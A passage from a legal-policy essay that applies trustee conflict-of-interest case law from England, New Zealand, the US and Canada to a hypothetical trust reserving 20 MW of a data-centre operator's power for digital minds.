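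The main authority is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Edge & Ors v Pension Ombudsman & Anor* (1999). A pension fund for industrial training boards had a surplus of £29.9 million. The trustees used £20.4 million of it: £10.9 million to reduce the employers' contributions, £2.9 million to reduce the employees' contributions, and £6.6 million for extra pension rights for people still employed on 1 April 1994. Existing pensioners got nothing beyond the usual cost-of-living increases. Eric Nicholson, who was to lose his job three months before that date after more than 25 years, complained that this was unfair.

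The Pensions Ombudsman agreed. He found that the trustees had not been impartial, and told those who were members of the fund to repay their own benefits. A High Court judge, the Vice-Chancellor, overturned both decisions. The fund's rules required some trustees to be current employees and let the trustees improve benefits. The judge called it "quite simply ridiculous" to exclude those trustees from improvements that other employees received. The ombudsman dropped this point on appeal, and Parliament had by then settled it in section 39 of the Pensions Act 1995. The Court of Appeal still remarked that the judge had been right.

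The appeal judges also found that the "so-called duty to act impartially" did not require equal treatment. Trustees must use a power for its proper purpose, consider what is relevant and ignore what is not, but they may then prefer one group to another. The trustees could favour current employees because the fund needed people to go on paying into it, and could take account of the employers' finances because the employers had to keep the fund solvent.

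This would give digital minds much weaker protection than a separate trust. The Operator could argue that its customers pay for the chips and that its own survival keeps the site running, and it might properly give dormant minds nothing for years. Those minds would be in much the same position as the pensioners, who had no more contributions to offer. Setting aside a fixed 20 MW for digital minds alone avoids that problem, because the Operator has no discretion to move the power to anyone else.

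*Edge* is also a weak precedent for an Operator that pays itself. The employee trustees received the same improvements as other employees, and the employers had to consent. The Operator alone would receive its $15 million. Still, a challenge might be harder to win than under the self-dealing rule. Atkinson (2021), in *Trustee-beneficiaries*, notes that when a trustee is among the people a power may benefit and uses it in its own favour, the challenger has to prove that it did so improperly.

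Trustees who doubt their authority can ask a court for directions. In *Re Drexel Burnham Lambert UK Pension Plan* (1994), the trustees of a plan that was winding up were also members who stood to gain from their own proposal for its surplus. Mr Justice Lindsay held that their conflict did not prevent the court from giving them directions. A court can also take over a decision when a conflict prevents the trustees from making it, according to a summary of *Re Egerton Trust Retirement Benefit Scheme* (2000). But a court may refuse to help, and New Square Chambers' *Court refuses to approve tainted fiduciary decision making (Schumacher v Clarke)* (2021) describes one such case. Four trustees, divided into two camps, sought approval of a settlement between themselves while each camp accused the other of acting improperly.

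The simpler solutions also have problems. Atkinson explains that a conflicted trustee can't simply abstain, because trustees must normally act unanimously unless the trust's terms allow otherwise. It can resign, but its replacement must consider the decision afresh. If the Operator resigned in favor of a friendly company that approved the 5 MW lease the next morning, a court would probably see through the arrangement. Resignation may also deprive the trust of knowledge it needs, since few outsiders would know the site as well as the Operator.

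A board with nominees from both sides would not remove the conflict either. Legal Guide's *Power & Duties* reproduces an Irish judgment about a pension fund whose trustees accepted €23.1 million from the employer, plus €14 million outside the fund. The three company nominees voted for the offer, the three worker nominees voted against it, and it passed on the chairman's casting vote. The beneficiaries, who thought the trustees should have demanded at least €129.2 million, sued and lost.

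### A settlor who is also a claimant

The settlor's choice matters because the property was the settlor's to give. Henry Sargeant could have left his farms to a stranger, so the children who received them had little reason to complain that he had chosen trustees with interests of their own. He was also dead by the time of the dispute, so he could gain nothing from a low price.

Neither reason fits an Operator that owned all 100 MW, wrote the deed and appointed itself. The *Sargeant* exception protects trustees who did not put themselves in conflict, and this one did. An Operator that had lobbied a legislature for the appointment would also struggle to rely on it. Self-appointment matters less under *Newman*, even though Clarke had funded the trust himself, because the exception for older rights does not depend on who chose the trustee.

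Even a legislature with no stake in the company represents human voters who want the compute. Governments whose conflicting duties come from statute face the same problem. And the digital minds will have agreed to nothing, whereas Charles Sargeant had signed the partnership agreement that helped create the conflict.

If humans owe digital minds nothing, there is a good case for allowing a conflicted trustee, because the share is a gift and even with such a trustee, digital minds are better off than with no share at all. But if the share is compensation for early AI systems, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest it might be, the human settlor is more like a debtor who wants to choose who looks after its creditor's money.

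Pension law has dealt with settlors of this kind, because employers who set up pension funds often want the surplus back. In *Mettoy Pension Trustees v Evans* (1989), the employer had collapsed, and its creditors would have gained from whatever the pensioners did not receive. Mr Justice Warner pointed out that members of a pension fund earn their rights by working, so they are not receiving a gift. According to Maitland Chambers' *Mettoy Pension Trustees Ltd v Evans & Ors (1989)*, the discretion over the surplus was fiduciary, and neither the receivers nor the liquidator could exercise it. Counsel's *UC Rusal Alumina Jamaica Ltd and others v Miller and others* reports a Jamaican case in which the Privy Council sent back the question whether an employer could legitimately refuse to let a surplus pay for an inflation increase. The judges in these cases did not assume that setting up the fund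 entitled an employer to do as it liked with the surplus.

On this approach, a human settlor could let the Operator keep its own 80 MW and remain in charge of the share, but could not authorise it to take any of the other 20 MW without approval from someone who had no use for the power. Operators may say that they would refuse to set anything aside under this rule, but they would still keep four-fifths of the site. If an operator also insists on being able to borrow from the remaining fifth, it is offering digital minds less than 20 MW.

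## What if every possible trustee is a rival claimant?

When a trustee has a conflict, the decision normally passes under trust law to someone else, such as a special fiduciary, a new trustee or a judge. But any human who took over from the Operator would still need power to heat a home and run computers, and so would gain a little whenever digital minds got less. If that disqualified a person, no human could hold the share. Courts in New Zealand have dealt with a smaller version of this problem, because the trustees of Māori land often also own part of the land next door.

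### *Fenwick v Naera*

The Tikitere Trust holds 32 hectares of Māori land above a geothermal field near Rotorua. It is an ahu whenua trust, a type the Māori Land Court sets up to manage land with many owners. The owners are the beneficiaries, and their number grows through inheritance, from 1,222 in 2009 to 1,377 in 2015.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Pirihira Fenwick, Wiremu Kingi and Hiwinui Heke v Jillian Naera* (2015), usually called *Fenwick v Naera*. In November 2008 the Tikitere trust and two neighbouring trusts, Paehinahina Mourea and Manupirua, signed a 52-year agreement to develop the geothermal field together. Paehinahina Mourea had 870 hectares, about 5,000 owners and most of the steam, while Manupirua had hot springs on a third of a hectare.

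A company that Tikitere owned received the exclusive right to explore the field and, if feasible, build a power station. It would pay each trust rent for the land it used. The two neighbours could also choose either royalties or the right to buy shares in the company at a nominal price. Manupirua chose royalties, while Paehinahina Mourea chose shares and ended up with 65% of the company, leaving Tikitere with 35%.

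Tikitere's five trustees had all voted for the deal, and three of them had links to the other side.

| Trustee | Stake in Tikitere | Stake in Paehinahina Mourea | Other links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirihira Fenwick | 1.89% | 4.71% | Trustee of Paehinahina Mourea, in which her family held at least 20% |
| Tai Eru | about 0.12%, through a family trust | about 0.045%, through the same family trust | Trustee of Manupirua |
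| Winnie Emery | none known | none known | Her husband was a trustee of Paehinahina Mourea |

Suppose the deal moved $1 million of value from Tikitere to Paehinahina Mourea, and each trust's owners shared the loss or gain in proportion to their stakes. Mrs Fenwick would lose about $19,000 through Tikitere and gain about $47,000 through Paehinahina Mourea. Mr Eru's family trust would lose about $1,200 and gain about $450, so it would do better if the terms favoured Tikitere.

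Seven owners challenged the deal in the Māori Land Court. At a meeting the court ordered in December 2009, the owners voted 89 to 39 against continuing with the venture.

### Small interests, colleagues' votes and good faith

The statute on Māori land forbids trustees to discuss or vote on a contract in which they have an interest, unless their only interest is as trustee of another trust. The Māori Land Court thought that Mrs Fenwick should have stayed away but that her presence had made no difference. Trustees of these trusts can decide by majority, and her colleagues had all supported the deal. The judge also did not believe that money had motivated her.

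The Supreme Court of New Zealand rejected this reasoning. Her colleagues' votes did not help because she had discussed the deal with them and might have influenced them without anyone noticing. Her good faith did not help either, since she might have been unaware of her own bias. The judges also doubted that a court could later work out who had influenced whom, because there would be few records from the time and the trustees would be reconstructing their discussions with hindsight.

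Mrs Fenwick's personal stake of 4.71% disqualified her, although she could have voted if she had been a trustee of both trusts with no stake of her own. Mrs Emery could vote. Mr Eru's stake was probably too small to matter (de minimis). The judges might not have had all the facts, so they left the final decision on all three to the Māori Land Court. They also warned that a very small interest in a very large transaction could still create a conflict.

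The self-dealing rule does not apply to a trustee whose interest in the other side of a deal is de minimis. The trustees had asked for a broader exception covering a limited interest, one large enough to raise suspicion. Under that exception, the deal would stand if the trustee showed that the price was adequate.

The judges doubted that this exception exists. One of the old cases cited for it was about a lender selling mortgaged property, and a lender, unlike a trustee, may put its own interests first. In another, the people challenging the sale wanted it undone only if the price had been too low. The judges did not decide the point because the exception could not have helped Mrs Fenwick, who was a trustee of both trusts in a major project and held nearly 5% of one of them. They also refused to treat her conflict as one the settlor had created, since the statute did not require neighbouring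 trusts to work together.

### Why the deal could survive

Under the ordinary self-dealing rule, any one of Tikitere's owners could have had the agreement set aside. The Court of Appeal reached that result, subject to the rights of innocent outsiders. The Supreme Court disagreed, but only for ahu whenua trusts.

It relied mainly on the purposes of the statute, which include helping owners develop their land. Many of these trusts are too small to do so alone, and because of kinship, their owners and trustees often have interests in neighbouring land. Automatic rescission would let one owner in a thousand block a project that nearly all the others wanted. The Māori Land Court also appoints the trustees, writes the terms of the trusts and supervises them closely, so it was well placed to choose a remedy.

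The judges listed factors for that court to weigh, including the benefits and risks for Tikitere, whether Tikitere got proper value and whether its neighbours got better terms. The court should also consider independent advice, other possible uses of the field, fairness to future owners, the cultural value of the land and how many well-informed owners supported the project. A fair price alone would not be enough. The list also includes the views of the unconflicted trustees, which is hard to reconcile with the ruling that their approval was irrelevant. The judges may have meant views formed without Mrs Fenwick in the room.

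If the Māori Land Court decided not to undo the deal, it could consider making the conflicted trustees hand over any profit. It could also leave the decision to new trustees, whose approval of the deal would count as a fresh decision. Justice William Young, who wrote separately, would have had the trustees or the court decide whether to seek rescission based only on what was best for Tikitere.

A trust for digital minds could likewise ban conflicted people from decisions but let a court choose the remedy when one of them took part anyway. That would make sense if unconflicted trustees were scarce. But the kinship that gave Māori trustees interests in neighbouring land also tied them to the owners they served, and nothing similar ties the Operator to digital minds. Tikitere's owners could also vote the project down at a meeting.

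### Mr Moke's lease

In the next major case, the Whaoa Trust had leased about 529 hectares of farmland to the Tumunui Trust in 1994, on terms that could run until 2032. Edward Moke was a trustee of both until he died in 2003, and had chaired the Whaoa Trust. He told the Māori Land Court about his Whaoa role when it appointed him to the Tumunui Trust in 1986, according to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand in *Kusabs v Staite* (2019). In 2009 the Whaoa trustees sued to undo the lease, claiming that it was too long and that the rent was far below market value.

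The High Court found in 2017 that Mr Moke had breached his duty of loyalty by acting on both sides. It left the lease in place but changed the rent clause. The Court of Appeal restored the original clause in 2019 and saw no need to decide whether Mr Moke had a conflict. The Supreme Court of New Zealand declined to be the first appeal court to decide that question in *Peter Daniel Staite & Ors v Andrew Marutuehu Kusabs & Ors* (2020), but left the Whaoa trustees free to return if the Court of Appeal would not revisit it. The Court of Appeal revisited it in a second judgment, dated 28 June 2022 according to the New Zealand Law Reports' *Kusabs v Staite* (2023), and the Whaoa trustees lost.

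The Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Peter Daniel Staite v Andrew Marutuehu Kusabs* (2022) summarises why the Court of Appeal concluded that a reasonable person who understood Māori landholding and custom would not have seen a real possibility of conflict. Mr Moke's interests in the two pieces of land were negligible, and he would have gained far more by favouring the Whaoa Trust, so he had no financial reason to help the tenant. Everyone involved knew that he served both trusts, and nobody suggested a conflict while he was alive. The lease also expressed kinship between three related groups.

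The court would have refused a remedy even if Mr Moke had breached his duty. The Whaoa Trust had received independent advice, the lease was not unfair when the trusts signed it, and unwinding it after so long would have been very difficult. In October 2022 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, 13 years after the case began.

*Kusabs* would help a human trustee whose only stake in the share was a slightly lower electricity bill, but it would not help the Operator much, because the Operator is also the tenant and has a large stake in favouring the tenant.

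### A $5 interest and a $15 million interest

The judges in *Fenwick* said that a trustee who also owns part of the trust will rarely have a real conflict. As long as the trustees treat all the owners alike, what benefits her will probably benefit the rest. The judges also thought that a trustee with small, similar stakes in two trusts would probably have no conflict if the trusts merged their existing operations to save money.

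These trustees shared an interest with the people they served. Humans share an interest with one another in having more compute and energy, but that interest conflicts with the interests of digital minds. A trustee with this conflict is acceptable only if her own stake is too small to influence her.

Suppose a trustee gives the 5 MW in the invented example, worth $50 million a year, to a region of ten million residents who benefit equally. Each resident, including the trustee if she lives there, gains $5. If the Operator takes the 5 MW instead, it alone gains $15 million in version A or $35 million in version B. On Lord Upjohn's test, a reasonable person would expect $15 million to sway a trustee, but not $5.

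Some cases would fall in between. A trustee who owned 0.1% of the Operator would have a stake of $15,000 in version A and $35,000 in version B, which could be enough to influence her when she decided on the lease each year. The warning in *Fenwick* about small interests in large transactions would apply to her.

American law makes a similar distinction for judges. The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a federal judge's pay, but the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Hatter* (2001) that this does not prevent a "non-discriminatory tax laid generally". A tax that everyone pays costs judges money too, but it gives Congress little power over judges in particular.

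New Zealand courts still treat benefits to particular trustees strictly, even though overlapping interests are common there. In a case over forestry contracts, a Māori landowner complained that trustees had paid their close relatives and businesses in which the trustees had a financial interest. The Māori Appellate Court's *Pook v Matchitt* (2019) recounts that the Māori Land Court undid the contracts and ordered the former trustees to repay significant sums, and that one of them appealed. In 2025 the Court of Appeal dealt with a trustee who had taken cash and free housing from a trust with 364 owners. He argued that Māori custom allowed this because of his standing as a leader, but the legal blog post *Maori Land* (nzbloglex, 2025) reports that the judges rejected the argument.

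### Judges who ruled on their own pay

Sometimes everyone who could decide a case has a personal stake in it. American federal judges were in this position when Congress cancelled or reduced their annual pay rises in four consecutive years. Thirteen judges sued, arguing that this unconstitutionally reduced their pay. A statute required any judge with a financial interest in a case to step aside, but every federal judge who could hear an appeal had one.

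In *United States v. Will* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court justices decided a case in which they had an interest. They relied on the rule of necessity, under which a judge with an interest must still hear a case "if it cannot otherwise be heard". If they had all stepped aside, nobody could have ruled on the claim. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* in the *Hatter* litigation later used the same rule to argue that the justices had to sit despite their interest, because only they could reconsider a Supreme Court precedent.

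The judges won for two of the four years and lost for the other two, depending on whether Congress had acted before the pay rise took effect. The 1976 law came too late because it was signed on 1 October, the day the rise began, but the 1978 law was signed on 30 September, the day before that year's rise was due.

The rule applies only if no less interested person can decide. In the first of the judges' two lawsuits, the trial court assigned the case to a judge who had taken office too recently to have a claim for the years in dispute. An Operator therefore could not invoke the rule by saying that every human wants energy, because many people have only a $5 interest and no stake in the Operator.

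The rule is also meant for judges. A trustee can usually ask a court for help, and the judges in *Fenwick* said that if Tikitere had lacked enough unconflicted trustees, the right course would have been to ask the Māori Land Court to approve the deal or appoint new trustees. Necessity would matter for the share mainly because human judges use energy too. Even if a court extended the rule to the Operator, the rule would let the Operator take part in the decision but would not let it keep the $15 million.

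### Do small stakes add up to a shared bias?

Digital minds lose the use of the same 5 MW whether it goes to the Operator or to ten million residents. The conflict rules treat the two cases differently because they address the trustee's temptation rather than the size of the digital minds' loss. If the gain were spread thinly enough among humans, the rules would not count the allocation as a conflict.

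The stakes would also grow with the share. At the same rent, all 20 MW for ten years would be worth $2 billion, or $200 for each resident. If digital minds eventually had a good claim to most of the world's resources, as Shulman and Bostrom think they might, a human trustee's standard of living could depend on her decisions. Her interest would no longer be de minimis, even though every other human shared it.

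Humans might also favour other humans even when they have no money at stake. A trustee may find it easier to imagine a hospital without power than a digital mind that has stopped running. In *Fenwick* the judges worried that one conflicted trustee might unconsciously influence four others, but at least two of those four had no known stake. If all five trustees share the same bias, none of them is likely to notice it.

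A larger board would make a shared bias worse. Suppose that in evenly balanced disputes each human trustee votes for the human side 60% of the time, independently of the others. A single trustee favours humans in 60% of these disputes. A majority of a nine-member board does so in about 73% of them, and a majority of a 99-member board in about 98%. Large groups cancel out errors that go in different directions, but not errors that go in the same direction. (The 60% is invented, and a real bias could be larger, smaller or absent.)

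*Will* is some evidence that decision-makers with a stake don't always favour their own side, because the justices ruled against their own colleagues for two of the four years. But the justices had precise dates to apply. A trustee deciding whether digital minds "need" 5 MW this winter has much more room to favour her own side, and a court reviewing her decision might share her assumptions. In *Kusabs* the court asked what a reasonable person who understood Māori landholding would think. If judges applied a similar test to the share, they would probably imagine a human who uses electricity and so has a competing interest too.

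### Choosing among the ways out

The simplest solution is to appoint the least conflicted trustee available. This could be a professional who owns no part of the Operator, receives a fixed fee and lives outside the region that the power station serves. Distance would help more with energy than with compute, because a trustee in Norway gains nothing from cheaper electricity in Ohio but may use online services that run there. The Māori Law Review's *Validity of trustee appointments* (2012) reports that in *Tito v Tito*, New Zealand's Court of Appeal suggested that the owners of a Māori land trust consider an independent professional as sole trustee, because the trust did so little. The share would need a trustee who understands data centres, and most such people work for companies like the Operator. A professional trustee could hire them as advisers without giving them a vote.

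Recusal, in which a conflicted person withdraws from a decision, works when one of several trustees has a particular interest. Mrs Fenwick could have avoided the problem by leaving both the discussion and the vote. But all humans use energy, so if everyone with an interest in it withdrew, no human would be left to decide. Withdrawal also does not always satisfy a court. nzbloglex (2022) describes Māori land trustees who bought a farm for $595,000 and a month later agreed, without an independent valuation, to let one of them, Mr Walters, have the farmhouse and four hectares for a third of that price. Mr Walters said that he had left the meeting for that part, but the Māori Land Court removed all the trustees, and an appeal against the ruling failed.

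Recusal would be even less useful inside the Operator. If the chief executive left the room, the managers who stayed would know what she wanted and would still depend on her for their jobs. The whole company would have to withdraw in favour of an outsider.

A formula fixed in advance handles shared bias better because it leaves less to the trustee's judgment. The people who write it may be biased too, but they decide only once, and critics can examine the result. Its wording also matters if the site grows. If the Operator expanded from 100 MW to 300 MW, a share written as "20% of capacity" would rise from 20 MW to 60 MW, while one written as "20 MW" would stay the same.

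*Will* and *Kusabs* both show how a formula can fail. In *Will*, American judges were supposed to get automatic pay rises based on private-sector salaries, but Congress overrode the formula four years in a row. The share would be safer if nobody could change its formula without several years' notice and the agreement of someone independent of the Operator.

In *Kusabs* the formula remained in place, but one side thought it was wrong. The tenant's rent was 5% of the land's value after deducting improvements, including those that earlier tenants had made since 1961. Suppose the land was worth $2 million, of which $800,000 came from earlier tenants' improvements and $200,000 from the current tenant's. The rent would be 5% of $1 million, or $50,000. If the lease deducted only the current tenant's improvements, as the High Court had wanted, the rent would be 5% of $1.8 million, or $90,000. A mistake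 in the formula for digital minds' share could cause them an equally large loss every year, so the terms should let an independent person correct it.

A mixed board would give some seats to human users and others to representatives of digital minds. By analogy with *Fenwick*, the trust's terms would have to authorise this, because the human members would discuss and vote on matters in which they had an interest. Equal numbers would not be enough to balance the board, because the chair, who would probably be human, would settle ties with a casting vote, as happened on the Irish pension board.

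The representatives could instead have a veto over any human use of the share, but a representative who always used it would also block good deals, such as renting out hours that digital minds could not use. Until digital minds can sit on the board, their representatives will be human and may have the same bias as everyone else. Digital minds that later took those seats would mostly want what the other beneficiaries wanted, as Tikitere's owner-trustees did on matters inside their own trust. However, they would have a reason to keep new minds from joining.

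## Do the rules bind a government that also serves the rival users?

Unlike a company, a government may have no choice about becoming a rival claimant. Suppose a legislature gives the share to a public power agency that has 100 MW. One statute requires the agency to supply homes and businesses, and another requires it to hold power for digital minds. The agency makes no profit, so its conflict is between two duties. A private trustee in that position would need the informed consent of both sides.

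Courts have considered whether governments also need that consent, mostly in disputes with Indigenous peoples whose land or water the government controlled. Unlike digital minds, these peoples had governments and rights of their own, so the comparison applies only to the trustee's position.

### Water for fish or for farms

The Truckee River runs from the Sierra Nevada to Pyramid Lake, a desert lake in Nevada. In 1859 the federal government set aside the lake and the land around it for the Paiute people, who fished there. After 1902 it built the Newlands project, which diverted the river to irrigate farms. In 1913 the government sued every water user on the river in Nevada to settle all their rights, and claimed water for both the reservation and the project. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nevada v. United States* (1983) describes what the government asked for and what a court-appointed expert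 proposed in 1924.

| | Reservation | Irrigation project |
|---|---|---|
| Flow claimed (cubic feet per second) | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flow proposed (cubic feet per second) | 58.7 | 1,500 |
| Land the water was for | 3,130 acres | up to 232,800 acres |
| Priority date | 1859 | 1902 |

In a shortage, the oldest rights come first, so the reservation's small right ranked ahead of the project's large one. The parties settled in 1935, after the government insisted on water for another 2,745 acres of the reservation. The court adopted the settlement as its final decree in 1944. The project has never irrigated more than about 65,000 acres.

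The government did not press a separate claim for the fish, and this mattered more than the irrigation figures. The expert's proposal gave the reservation 12,412 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover one acre one foot deep). Keeping the lake at a constant level takes about 385,000 acre-feet, 31 times as much, according to *Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe of Indians v. Morton* (Gesell, 1973), a federal trial judge's decision about the same river. Between 1920 and 1940 the lake lost about 20,000 acres of its surface. A delta cut its fish off from their spawning grounds, and two species nearly died out.

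In 1973 the government went back to court and asked for enough water to maintain the lake and its fish. In the Department of the Interior's *Interior Seeking Appeal of Ruling Denying Water to Pyramid Lake Tribe* (1977), the department's chief lawyer contended that the government's former lawyers had ignored the Tribe's rights because they cared more about water for the project. The defendants, who included about 3,800 project farmers, replied that the 1944 decree had settled the matter.

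### Why the Supreme Court let the division stand

The justices unanimously agreed with the farmers. A final judgment normally stops the parties, and anyone they represented, from bringing the same claim again, even on grounds they didn't raise the first time. The government had claimed the reservation's full water rights in 1913, so the court treated water for the fish as part of that claim. The decree bound the Tribe because the government had represented it.

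The appeal court had made an exception for the dispute between the Tribe and the project, reasoning from trust law that the government had compromised its undivided loyalty to the Tribe by representing both. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the comparison with a private trustee could not decide the case. Congress had given the Interior Department both jobs, so the government could not follow "the fastidious standards of a private fiduciary", who breaches its duty merely by representing conflicting interests without consent. The Supreme Court accepted that private trust law might describe the government's duty well where only the government and a tribe were involved.

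The government also argued that it was only moving its own water from one use to another. The court replied that the government held little more than legal title to the project's water, and that the beneficial interest belonged to the farmers who had put the water to use. On this view, the government had two sets of beneficiaries and could not take water from one to make up for failing the other.

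The justices also doubted that the conflict had caused the loss. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, the part of the department responsible for tribes, may have decided on its own not to press for the fishery. In 1926 its head wrote that the Indians should look beyond fishing and hunting for at least part of their living. But the trial judge had found that senior officials resolved a foreseeable conflict between two bureaus, and that their decisions extinguished the claimed fishery right. Even without an outside order, the bureau's officials might have known what the department wanted.

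The Tribe sued the government in 1951 for failing to secure enough water for the fishery, and later settled for $8 million. Justice Brennan joined the 1983 decision on the understanding that the Tribe had a remedy against the government for breach of duty.

Royster (1995), in *Equivocal Obligations*, answers that damages do not replace water rights. A tribe could use the money to buy water only if someone would sell, and the purchased rights would almost certainly rank behind much older ones. She also points out that a tribe can object too early or too late. In *White Mountain Apache Tribe v Hodel* (1986), a tribe objected to the government's conflict of interest before a water case had ended, and the court held that it could not judge the conflict in advance. Under *Nevada*, an objection made after the case ends is too late.

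### A stricter duty over the same river

The government did not always get such lenient treatment. In September 1972 the Interior Secretary, Rogers Morton, decided how much water the project's irrigation district could take during the next year. Agencies and outside experts had recommended between 287,000 and 396,000 acre-feet. Morton chose 378,000, which one of his assistants called a "judgment call". Five months earlier, he had asked the Justice Department to sue for the Tribe's water, according to the Department of the Interior's *Court Test Sought To Determine Water Rights Of Pyramid Lake Indians* (1972).

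The Tribe sued Morton, and Gesell held that Morton had no right to look for a compromise. As a fiduciary, Morton had to do everything in his power to send the lake all the water that no decree or contract required him to give the district, and he had to justify any diversion precisely. He had ignored one of the two decrees that limited the farms' water, and had let the district deliver water almost on demand, with little to prevent waste.

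Gesell eventually set the limit himself. He allowed 350,000 acre-feet for the year already under way and 288,129 for the next, nearly a quarter less than Morton's figure. His rules also required the district to measure water better, charge farmers by volume and serve only land with a proven right. The court awarded the Tribe $106,000 for its legal fees and costs (Environmental Law Reporter, *Pyramid Lake Paiute Tribe of Indians v. Morton*, 1973), but an appeals court reversed the award (Environmental Law Reporter, entry on the appeal, 1974).

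Royster reconciles the two cases by suggesting that courts hold the government to a strict duty when a tribe can show actual or likely harm. That does not fully explain *Nevada*, because the lake had visibly shrunk. A better explanation is that Gesell left the existing decrees alone and dealt only with water they did not give to the farmers, whereas in *Nevada* the Tribe needed water the farmers already owned. But Gesell was a trial judge writing a decade before *Nevada*, and an agency with two statutory jobs would cite the Supreme Court's decision over his.

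The government has less excuse when it takes something for its own use. In 1942 an oil company found gas containing helium on Navajo land, did not want to produce it, and transferred its lease to the federal Bureau of Mines. Nobody told the tribe until afterwards. In 1966, Royster recounts, the Court of Claims compared the government to a fiduciary who keeps an opportunity from the beneficiary and seizes it for himself. The court found a breach of duty even though the country may have needed the helium for the war.

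### When "in trust" creates no trust

The Agency might also argue that it was never a trustee. The British government won on that argument in *Tito v. Waddell (No. 2)* (1977), where Megarry also gave what became the usual English statement of the self-dealing rule.

Banaba, or Ocean Island, was a British-ruled Pacific island of about 1,500 acres, most of it rich in phosphate. The British, Australian and New Zealand governments set up a commission that mined it for fertiliser. The islanders said the commission had kept prices and royalties low to help Australian and New Zealand farmers, according to the 1975 newspaper report *Judge leaves for Ocean Island*.

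In 1931 the resident commissioner, a colonial official, fixed the royalty on land the colony had taken compulsorily for mining. A local ordinance required him to hold the money "in trust" for the islanders. They argued that the Crown had in effect leased the land to itself too cheaply, which would break the self-dealing rule.

Megarry distinguished trusts in the "lower sense", which courts enforce, from trusts in the "higher sense", which are government responsibilities. A statute may use "trust" in either sense. He held that the Crown's duties to the Banabans were governmental, so the self-dealing claim failed, although he found that the Crown had seriously breached those duties. The islanders did better with a separate contract claim over a promise to replant the mined land. Seed (1976), writing from the office of the government's lawyers, thought that the judgment held "little comfort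 for the Banabans" but that the Crown could not be completely satisfied either.

Megarry suggested that the government make a voluntary payment. Hansard (1977), the record of Britain's Parliament, quotes a minister's reply that the government had long intended to help the Banabans, subject to the outcome of the case. The "higher" trust is therefore weaker for a beneficiary, because any payment depends on the government's goodwill.

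American courts have made a similar distinction based on what a statute requires. Royster describes two Supreme Court decisions about timber on Indian land. In 1980 the court held that a general statute on landholding did not make the government responsible for managing the timber. In 1983 it held that detailed timber statutes did, and that the government could owe damages for managing the timber badly.

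*Arizona v Navajo Nation* (2023) made this line more important. The Navajo argued that their 1868 treaty required the federal government to assess their water needs, plan how to meet them and perhaps build pipelines. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. The majority held that the treaty reserved water for the reservation but that its text did not require the government to take active steps to secure it, and declined to infer such a duty from general trust law. Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that the Navajo were asking only for the government to identify the water rights it held for them.

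### When the land was already theirs

Canadian courts have been more willing to enforce a government's duty when the property did not come from the government. In *Guerin v The Queen* (1984), the Musqueam band in Vancouver surrendered 162 acres of its reserve so that the Crown could lease the land to a golf club. Officials then signed a lease on worse terms than the band had accepted, including a 15% cap on the first rent increase. The band did not receive a copy of the lease for 12 years.

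The Supreme Court of Canada restored an award of $10 million. Justice Dickson, who gave the leading judgment, distinguished cases like *Tito* because the band's interest in its land existed before any statute or government grant. The Crown had also taken control of the bargaining, since the band could not lease the land directly to the club. When officials found they could not get the promised terms, they should have gone back to the band.

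*Wewaykum Indian Band v Canada* (2002) involved a government serving two groups, unlike *Guerin*, where the golf club was a private tenant. Two related bands each claimed the other's reserve on Vancouver Island, partly because of a clerical error in an old government list, and sought compensation from the Crown. Justice Binnie described the Crown as "no ordinary fiduciary", because it represents many interests, some of which inevitably conflict.

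The court held that while the Crown was still creating a reserve from public land, it owed the bands loyalty, good faith and ordinary care. It could consider other people's interests, but it had to be even-handed between the bands. Once a reserve existed, the Crown also had to protect the band's interest in it from exploitation. Both bands lost. The Supreme Court of Canada later applied this protective duty to reserve land flooded for a hydroelectric project, in *Southwind v Canada* (2021).

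### What would decide a case against the Agency

Under *Nevada*, the Agency probably wouldn't need consent to serve both sides, because its two statutes require it to. But this would excuse only what the statutes require. If the Agency used 5 MW of the share to run its own computers, which neither statute requires, the helium case would be the closer comparison. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by giving the share to a separate body with no other customers.

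The Agency's duty would also depend on how the statute defined the digital minds' share of power. If the statute promised them "adequate power", no specific amount would yet be theirs, and the Agency could balance their needs against its customers', as the Crown could before a reserve existed. If it set aside 20 MW, measured at the servers and with priority in a shortage, the Agency would have a definite interest to protect. After *Arizona v Navajo Nation*, the statute should also specify who must build the transformers and connections, since a right to 20 MW is of little use without them.

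Suppose digital minds have a right to 20 MW but receive only 10, while customers have contracts for 70 MW but use 80. Under Gesell's approach, the Agency could not split the disputed 10 MW. It would have to hold customers to their contracts and deliver the 10 MW to the digital minds. If the minds already had their 20 MW, Gesell's approach would give them no claim to more.

By the time of the settlement talks in the Truckee case, the farmers had their own irrigation district, which opposed extra water for the reservation, but a federal bureau still represented the Tribe. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the two sides were opposed enough for the decree to bind them both. By analogy, a division might bind both sides if the Agency's customers had an independent association and an office inside the Agency represented digital minds. That would protect digital minds poorly, because the Agency's director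 could overrule the office or dismiss its head. They would need a lawyer whom the Agency could not instruct before any division became final.

A final decree can make a lawyer's mistake permanent. Suppose a court permanently divides all 100 MW, and the Agency's lawyers claim 1 MW to preserve stored digital minds but nothing to run them. Thirty years later, homes and factories depend on the other 99 MW. Under *Nevada*, the decree would bind the digital minds, and they would have to seek money from the Agency. This would be harsher than the result for the Tribe, because the minds might not have existed when the lawyers made their mistake. Courts already bind unborn beneficiaries through representatives, which weakens the argument that nobody can represent a being that does not exist.

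The farmers had good reason to want finality, since a court could otherwise take away water their farms depended on. A factory owner would feel the same about electricity. A legislature could partly address this concern by making the first division provisional and fixing in advance how much electricity a later review could reallocate. The Nevada court similarly put the proposed water rights into effect temporarily in 1926 so that it could adjust them. It still had not made them final almost ten years later, when a long drought revived interest in a settlement.

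### Should elected governments balance the claims?

Unlike a family trustee, who owes nothing to the neighbours, a government has duties to nearly everyone it governs. If a storm cut the Agency's output in half, most people would want officials they could vote out to decide how to share what was left, and to consider hospitals as well as digital minds. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the Interior Department's divided responsibilities reflected the nature of democratic government. Brennan emphasised that the farmers, who had done nothing wrong, were relying on promises made to their families two or three generations earlier, and that the river did not have enough water for everyone.

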